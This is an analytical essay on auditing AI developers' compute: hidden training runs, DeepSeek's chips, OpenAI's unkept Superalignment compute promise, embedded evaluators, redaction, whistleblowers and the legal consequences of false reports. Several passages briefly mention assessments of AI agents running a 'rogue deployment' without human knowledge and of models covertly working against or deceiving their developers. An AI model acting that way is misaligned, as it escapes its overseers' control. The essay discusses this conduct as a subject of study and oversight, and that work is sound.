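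The other 96% could have ordinary explanations, so it should not be treated as evidence of a secret model. SemiAnalysis thought that about 30,000 of the chips were H20s, which have about 15% of the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Counted in H100-equivalents, the fleet was about half as large as the number of chips suggests. Some of the chips may have arrived after the run. DeepSeek also shared chips with High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it, and needed some for experiments and for serving users. DeepSeek did not claim in its technical report to account for the fleet, so an auditor would first have to ask for the missing declarations.

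### Later evidence about DeepSeek's chips

US officials and press reports later alleged, without publishing technical evidence, that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which Nvidia cannot export to China without a US licence. In November 2026, Will DePue published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

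Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. The exact numbers depend partly on how the software divides the work among a chip's processor cores, and traces of them remain in the finished weights. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting conditions and chip layouts for one that would reproduce them. The results matched the developer's public statement for all 24 models whose hardware was known.

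DeepSeek-V3 matched a Hopper chip, the type DeepSeek said it had used. The method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so it does not show whether DeepSeek used the exact chip it named. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. DePue also reproduced the match for the smaller version, V4-Flash, on a physical Blackwell chip.

The match is strong evidence about which hardware created the starting weights. It makes training on Blackwell chips likely, but DeepSeek could in principle have created the starting weights on a Blackwell chip and trained the model on a different type of chip. Unemployment Labs also says the match does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

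In the same analysis, DePue estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range from 750 to 6,000. To test the method, DePue applied it to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because DePue took the number of training tokens from DeepSeek and assumed 35% utilisation, almost exactly what DeepSeek's own figures imply. The estimate also covers only one run, so it cannot show how many other chips the company had.

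In September 2026, The Information reported that the United States had accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of distilling other companies' models on a large scale. If that is true, a compute balance that covers only DeepSeek's own chips would leave out some of the compute behind its models.

| Claim | Basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours | DeepSeek's report | Disclosed and plausible, but unaudited |
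| V3 learned from R1 | DeepSeek's report | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips | SemiAnalysis | Outside estimate |
| V3 started on Hopper chips | Traces in the weights | Well supported, but the exact chip is unknown |
| V4 started on Blackwell chips | Traces in the weights | Well supported |
| DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips | Inference from its starting weights | Likely |
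| DeepSeek obtained Blackwell chips illegally | Officials and press reports | Alleged |
| DeepSeek distilled other companies' models on a large scale | US government | Alleged |

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A compute audit can also check whether a company is keeping a promise about how it will use its chips. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but the team lasted less than a year.

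*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed budgets each quarter, and its leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team got about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI has since said that it promised the compute to AI safety work in general, not to that team.

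An auditor would have struggled to test the promise as OpenAI worded it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Team's share | Due after ten months (H100-hours) | Due after four years (H100-hours) |
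|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 chips throughout | 146 million | 701 million |
| 5% each year | 5,000 chips throughout | 37 million | 175 million |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 chips, then 17,000 | 7 million | 175 million |

A team with 1 to 2% of this compute would have received 7 to 15 million H100-hours in ten months. That breaks the promise under the first two readings but not the third, under which no audit could have shown a breach before the final year.

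The base is just as important. "Secured" compute might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would raise the amount due. Fixing the base in July 2023 also made the promise a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 20,000 would have been little more than 1% of them.

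The promise also needed to specify a unit of compute. An A100 has about a third of the peak 8-bit speed of its successor, the H100. If a team had a fifth of a company's chips, all A100s, and everyone else had H100s, the team would have only about 7% of the company's computing power. The company would still have kept its promise if compute were counted in chip-hours.

With these terms settled, the audit would have been fairly simple. The job log lists an owner for each job, so the auditor could have added up the compute used by the team's jobs each quarter, compared the total with the budget and checked whether managers had refused requests. If the promise covered safety work throughout the company, the auditor would also have had to decide which other jobs counted. Comparing available with declared compute would not have helped much, because the result is the same whichever team gets the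 chip-hours.

Anthropic has since shown that a company can estimate such a share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. If research and development made up two-thirds of the company's total compute, roughly the share Downing reported for the first half of the year, safety work took about 4% of the total. The 6% estimate covers one week and comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let outside evaluators monitor measurements of this kind.

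### What should the auditor do about a gap?

Baker and colleagues suggest five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity. They are writing about agreements between states, but most of the steps would also suit a company audit.

An auditor can ask the developer to explain a gap. Arms control treaties have sometimes set up a standing commission of experts from both sides to clear up misunderstandings before they become disputes. The invented developer's unexplained 4.6 million chip-hours are well below the alarm level of 21.8 million, so a meeting and a list of questions would be enough. The auditor could ask whether an earlier run continued into the period, whether technicians had recorded all the broken chips, and whether any team had run jobs outside the scheduler. If the answers explain only half the remainder, the auditor need only report the rest with its margin of error and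 add it to the running total for later audits.

To investigate the suspicious part of a project, the auditor can temporarily check more jobs, interview more people or install more sensors at one site. Doing this everywhere would cost too much. The inconvenience also gives developers a reason to keep good records. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant redo its inventory.

A gap of 29.6 million chip-hours needs explaining, but how urgently depends on where the 50% MFU figure came from. If the auditor chose a high figure to be cautious, they should expect an honest developer to fall short of it. If the figure came from a timed test, the gap is much more serious. The auditor should therefore begin by repeating a few segments of the training run with the developer's original software.

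If the test reduces the standard error of the whole balance to 5 million chip-hours, as in the earlier error budget, the alarm level falls to about 8.2 million. At a measured MFU of 40%, the remainder is 4.6 million and the auditor can stop. At 50%, the remainder is still 29.6 million, almost six standard errors, so measurement error is no longer a believable explanation.

The developer might then say that the chips sat idle for 25 million chip-hours while engineers repaired faults and restarted the run. Idle time equal to a fifth of the declared run should have left repair tickets, restart messages in the logs and long periods of lower power use. If the chips drew full power throughout, the auditor would have to look for another workload running on them.

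**The auditor could use more intrusive checks.** A confidential check may tell the auditor only whether a job passed, to protect the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could agree to release more detail. A few kilobytes would be far too little to steal a large model but could still reveal an algorithm. People could also inspect declarations that only software had examined before. The developer's own employees would inspect them first, since they may already have access, and the auditor would read the code only as a last resort.

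For the invented developer, this step would make sense if the timed test confirmed 50% and neither logs nor interviews explained the missing time. The auditor would ask to see the job history, saved files and network records for the chips and weeks in question. A refusal would leave the gap unexplained but would not prove that a hidden model exists, because the developer might be protecting a customer or a legitimate trade secret.

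In an extreme case, the auditor could demand that the developer turn off some or all of its known clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips, but it would not stop one at a hidden site or undo a run that had already finished. At the rental prices used earlier, the hypothetical developer's fleet would rent for about $1.6 to $3.8 million a day, so a two-week pause would cost $22 to $53 million, not counting lost customers.

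Companies have paused training for reasons other than a compute gap. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had stopped AI training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced that pause itself, whereas a private auditor could demand one over a compute gap only if a contract or a law allowed it.

A gap of 29.6 million chip-hours in a period that has already ended would not justify a pause by itself. The auditor would need some sign that the work was continuing, such as unexplained traffic among the same chips this week. Even then, pausing those chips first would be less disruptive than stopping the whole fleet.

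If investigators can never prove a violation, a developer could hide one large project in several ambiguous gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could deter this by imposing only part of a penalty, or by imposing it with some probability. Under a cap on research compute, for example, a regulator might deduct some of the unexplained chip-hours from the developer's next allowance.

Such a penalty would be reasonable only after a focused investigation. If the regulator deducted 29.6 million chip-hours because the auditor had assumed a high MFU, it would be penalizing the developer for having slow software. A deduction would be easier to defend if a timed test had confirmed the gap and the developer had withheld the records. The gap of 4.6 million chip-hours should lead to no penalty, since ordinary errors could easily account for it.

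## Who carries out the audit and what they are allowed to see

Who the auditor is determines whether the hypothetical developer has to hand over its job history, saved files and network records. A private firm can ask only for what its contract covers. A regulator may be able to demand the records but lack staff who can read a training log.

### Five kinds of auditor

The ratings below are judgements about how well each kind would suit a compute audit.

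| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Legal power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | Low if the developer picks and pays them | High for accounts and contracts, uneven for AI | None beyond the contract | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Medium to high if donors pay | High for AI models, low for data centre contracts | None beyond the agreement | Deep at a few companies |
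| Government bodies | High towards developers, lower towards politicians | Uneven | High at home, low abroad | Whatever the law allows |
| Cloud providers | Low, because the developer is a customer | High for hardware | None beyond the rental contract | Good for chips they rent out, none elsewhere |
| International inspectors | High if rival states share control | Untested, since no such body exists for AI | Whatever a treaty grants | Sites that the treaty covers |

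Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because it can't audit a role it lacks. A compute audit would need someone who has run large training jobs, someone who can read data centre leases, an electrical engineer and a network specialist. An accounting firm can check leases and invoices, but it probably employs few people who could tell whether an MFU of 40% is believable. Nonprofit evaluators have the opposite problem, so a joint team might work better.

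Cloud providers are better suited to supplying evidence for an audit than to carrying it out. They hold billing records that the developer cannot easily alter, but they know little about chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere. Some also have a financial stake in developers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI.

Lifland would ideally like governments to support the auditors who verify compute disclosures. A private team can draw up the balance from the developer's records. Government support would be most useful when auditors need information from outside the developer, because only a public authority can compel a chip seller, a landlord or a front company to answer questions and hand over records.

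International inspectors would matter mainly if states agreed to limit AI, because a government would hardly trust an auditor that its rival had hired.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes from the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose founder, Miles Brundage, was the first author of the 2020 report that suggested compute accounting. The paper proposes grading audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A compute balance based only on the developer's own logs would belong near the bottom of that scale. Supplier confirmations, sensors and a search for hidden sites would move it up.

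### What outside evaluators can see now

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, has unusually deep access to Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

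METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute. The team therefore saw some of the figures that a compute audit needs, but used them to estimate the pace of progress, which doesn't show whether a company's declared uses add up to the compute it had.

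METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed whole companies rather than single models. It considered whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. If such agents ran on the company's own chips, they would use compute that no manager had declared. A compute balance could help find a large rogue deployment, but a few agents would use too little compute to distinguish from measurement error.

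OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but considers the pilot a retreat from Altman's promise.

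| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Closest it comes to a compute account |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | Data on training compute |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of that one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected records of training and internal use |
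| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The training runs it monitors |

None of the published descriptions of these assessments mentions reconciling total compute or checking how the company allocates it. METR could examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run perfectly and still not know how many other runs there were. Anthropic plans to let outsiders monitor figures such as the share of research compute that goes to safety. This is closer to checking allocation, but outsiders couldn't use a share to detect chips missing from the total.

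The company also controls the scope of the audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce notes that the arrangement "is not comparable" to employee-level access, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

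A compute auditor could also show in the balance how much compute each refusal affects. Suppose the invented developer refused to show the records behind 3 million chip-hours of experiments. The auditor would report 4.6 million chip-hours as unexplained and another 3 million as unverified, so that readers could see how much compute is supported only by the developer's word.

### California's laws and the federal bills

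Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

When SB 813 passed the California legislature, Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state's Government Operations Agency would have to certify verifiers by 1 January 2028. Under AB 1405, the agency has to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out covered audits.

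According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a "covered AI audit" is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A compute balance would therefore fall under the definition only if some other state law required one. SB 53 comes closest, because its threshold of 10^26 operations gives an auditor a reason to check the training compute of individual models, but it does not require a company to account for everything else its chips did.

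Illinois has gone further in one respect, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July requiring major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year.

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government a role: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. If Lifland is right that a company can evade almost any restriction on unmonitored compute, enforcing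 such a limit would require compute accounts.

### Who pays?

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it discloses on its website that it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from developers. Its investigation of the hack involving Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. Stan adds that METR's analysis ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

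METR could probably have paid for the tokens itself. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, and the credits were worth less than 1% of that. Buying its own tokens would remove an easy objection, but METR would still depend on developers for access, which donors cannot provide.

If the auditor in a compute audit repeats segments of a training run on chips that the developer lends, the developer controls the equipment used to check its own claims. The auditor should therefore rent comparable chips from someone else or use a facility that neither side controls alone.

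Private firms bring more money to audits, but they also have more conflicts of interest. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Its criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

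An evaluator can develop close ties to the company it evaluates, as Goodfire has with OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so the work resembles consulting more than auditing.

Financial regulation may be a better model. Companies that sell shares in the United States pay a fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. A similar fee on large AI developers could pay for compute audits directly. If a public body also chose the auditor, a developer could not pick a lenient one.

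Social ties can bias auditors, as money can. Chiodo warns that evaluators who work beside a company's staff and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Compute accounting may suffer less from this than other evaluations because more of it is arithmetic on records, but the auditor still has to choose an MFU, and one who is friendly with the staff can choose a value that suits the company. Rotating auditors and having a second team recalculate the balance would help.

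### Who can redact the findings?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of its research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

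The terms at OpenAI are similar. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from Apollo Research's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the agreement. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last rule would defeat the purpose of a compute audit, because the auditor could not publish findings about a secret model, which by definition the company has not released.

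Compute figures are likely to be redacted. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive facts it cannot share publicly. An auditor might therefore see the full compute accounts but be able to publish only that they were satisfactory.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Claims about chip-hours are more precise, but an auditor's conclusion still depends on judgement. From the same records, one auditor could report an unexplained remainder of 2.3% by assuming 40% MFU, while another could report 14.7% by assuming 50%.

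The developer's MFU is a real secret that an audit report could reveal. If the auditor published that the invented run took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and 125 million chip-hours, a competitor could divide one by the other and learn that the developer reached 40% MFU. The auditor could instead publish the remainder as a percentage of available compute under several assumed values of MFU, explain how it tested the true value, and give the measured value only to a regulator. For the invented developer, the published remainder at 40% MFU would be 2.3%, with an upper limit of about 13% at 95% confidence.

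Someone outside the company should also receive the complete report. Under Transluce's agreement, the unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than sending it only to the managers whose work Transluce assessed, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under review.

### Checking the totals without taking the secrets

The auditor has to examine a lot of information but needs to take very little of it away. A workable procedure for the invented developer might go as follows.

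Before the auditor arrives, the developer freezes its job log and gives the auditor a hash of it, so that any later change can be detected. The auditor then works in the developer's offices and on its computers, and may read and search the log but not copy it. Random labels replace customers' names, and the log contains token counts but no conversations. The auditor can add up the tokens for each label and compare the totals with the bills. For a small random sample of labels, the developer shows the auditor the customer's contract and payment, which helps to expose front companies.

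Code and training data stay where they are. For most sampled jobs, the auditor needs to see only enough of the code to tell what kind of work it was, and one of the developer's engineers can scroll through it while the auditor watches. Computations that need to be repeated are rerun in a sealed facility, which reports whether the results match and how long the rerun took. Suppliers and cloud providers send their confirmations straight to the auditor, since those contain no model weights or code.

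At the end of the audit, both sides inspect a worksheet that lists the totals, their standard errors and any unresolved items. A 10-kilobyte worksheet could hold only a hundred-millionth of the hypothetical model's one terabyte of weights. It might still contain a valuable technical detail, so the developer checks it before it leaves the building. The developer may object to an item, but the auditor should record each deletion.

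People can leak secrets in conversation as well as through files. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda", and restricts each model's outputs to the researchers evaluating it. Staff also learn not to confirm that they lack access to something, since this can reveal who has it. An auditor with several competing AI companies as clients would know the size and efficiency of each one's fleet, so it would need separate teams that could not read one another's files.

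Auditors also make attractive targets for hackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A firm that held worksheets for every leading developer would attract more determined attackers, which is a good reason to leave the underlying records with the developers.

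### Cost, surveillance and power

The cost looks manageable, at least without new hardware. For example, ten auditors working full-time for three months at $300,000 a year each would cost $750,000. Repeating 59 segments of the training run would take 740,000 chip-hours, worth about $0.5 to $1.2 million at the earlier rental prices. The total of $1.2 to $1.9 million is less than 1% of what the fleet would cost to rent for the period. Taps and sensors could cost much more, and paying ten auditors would ruin a small company with a few hundred chips. Exempting fleets below a certain size from compulsory audits would protect such companies, and small fleets cannot hide large runs.

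The objection about surveillance is stronger. A log that links each job to an employee and each token count to a customer would show its reader who works on what and which businesses rely on AI. The auditor can check the balance without names, and random labels can replace most of them in the log. Investigations are harder without names, so the auditor should have to state which gap or false entry justifies looking up a person. A rule against using the records for tax, immigration or employment decisions would also help, though a government could later repeal it.

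Critics of concentrated power can argue that a government that knows every company's compute could favour its friends and harass its opponents, especially if it can also shut down chips. They can also argue that a small group of certified auditors might gain influence over which companies can operate. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's bills because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing.

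Without audits, a few companies could build very capable systems that nobody outside knows about, which also concentrates power. The best safeguard is probably to have one body set the limits, another draw up the compute balance, and a court hear appeals before anyone loses access to their chips. The objection that audits concentrate power is strongest against a single agency that does all three.

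### What employees can add

An auditor who has the records still needs people to explain what the numbers mean. Chiodo argues in Krywko's article that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that they need access to people above all. A job log with millions of entries poses this problem. An engineer might be able to explain in a minute why 2,000 chips have no entry for March, or might admit that auditors were not supposed to ask about the gap.

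The choice of interviewees strongly affects the chance of finding someone who knows about a hidden training run. Suppose the invented developer has 1,000 employees and 40 know about such a run. If the auditor interviewed fifteen employees chosen at random, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them knew. If the auditor instead chose fifteen at random from the 100 people who run the clusters, and 20 of those 100 knew, the chance would be 97%. The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to them without their managers present, and ask several of them separately about the same weeks and machines.

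People who know about a secret run may not report it. If each of the 40 had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. With only five people, it would fall to 23%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because people who share a secret often share the same reasons for keeping it. Fewer people may also need to know about a secret run as AI agents take over more of the engineering.

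Interviews help less if the auditor cannot use what it hears. Apollo Research may publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This restriction is tolerable for a compute audit because a tip usually leads to physical evidence. If an engineer mentions an undeclared building, for example, the auditor can confirm the tip from the building's electricity bill and lease.

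Employees also need to be able to raise concerns without waiting for an auditor to ask. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation to people who report concerns in good faith, and requires managers to pass reports on promptly. An internal channel works for reporting an unauthorised job run by a small team, but it is much less useful when senior managers ordered the concealment, since the report may end up with them.

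SB 53 protects employees who report concerns outside the company, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A technician who notices that the inventory omits 5,000 chips might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but leaving chips off a voluntary inventory may not be illegal.

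A law on compute audits should make it illegal to mislead the auditor. It should also protect anyone who works on the chips or their records, including contractors, when they report to the auditor or regulator, and override confidentiality agreements for those reports. The protection should cover reports that are honestly mistaken, because someone who sees only one cluster cannot know whether its work appears elsewhere in the accounts.

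### Where to publish, and what happens if the report is false

A company's legal exposure for a false compute report depends heavily on where it publishes the report.

| Route | Likely consequence of a false figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | Damage to reputation, and possibly a claim for deceiving customers | The company can stop publishing |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | The law does not require compute totals |
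| Answer to a request from the European Commission | A fine that can reach 3% of worldwide turnover | The public may never see the answer |
| Financial disclosure | Lawsuits by investors, and penalties for the company and its executives | Covers only what matters to investors |

Voluntary reports are the easiest to start with, and they let a company try out its methods without fear that every error will end in court. This lower legal risk also makes them weak evidence when the company has something to hide.

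A safety framework is somewhat stronger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53 and other laws, describes how it handles risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company could add a compute disclosure to such a document. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So a company whose framework promised accurate public compute accounts could be fined for falsifying them.

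The fine is small compared with the cost of the compute. Renting chips for the hypothetical developer's hidden job of 25 million chip-hours would cost about $16 to $39 million, and a single $1 million penalty would add between 3 and 6%.

Financial disclosures have far more legal force. If the registration statement for a share sale misstates something important to investors, buyers can sue the company even if the error was honest. Once the company's shares trade publicly, its chief executive and finance chief must certify its regular reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Employees also have a financial reason to come forward, because the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

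However, securities law protects investors, and a hidden training run may be too cheap to concern them. Even $39 million is less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The commission warns companies not to judge importance by size alone, so a small omission might count if it concealed a breach of the law or of a major public promise. But investors would have to prove that in court, years after the training run had ended. A direct legal duty to give the auditor complete accounts, with penalties proportional to the missing compute, would be simpler to enforce.
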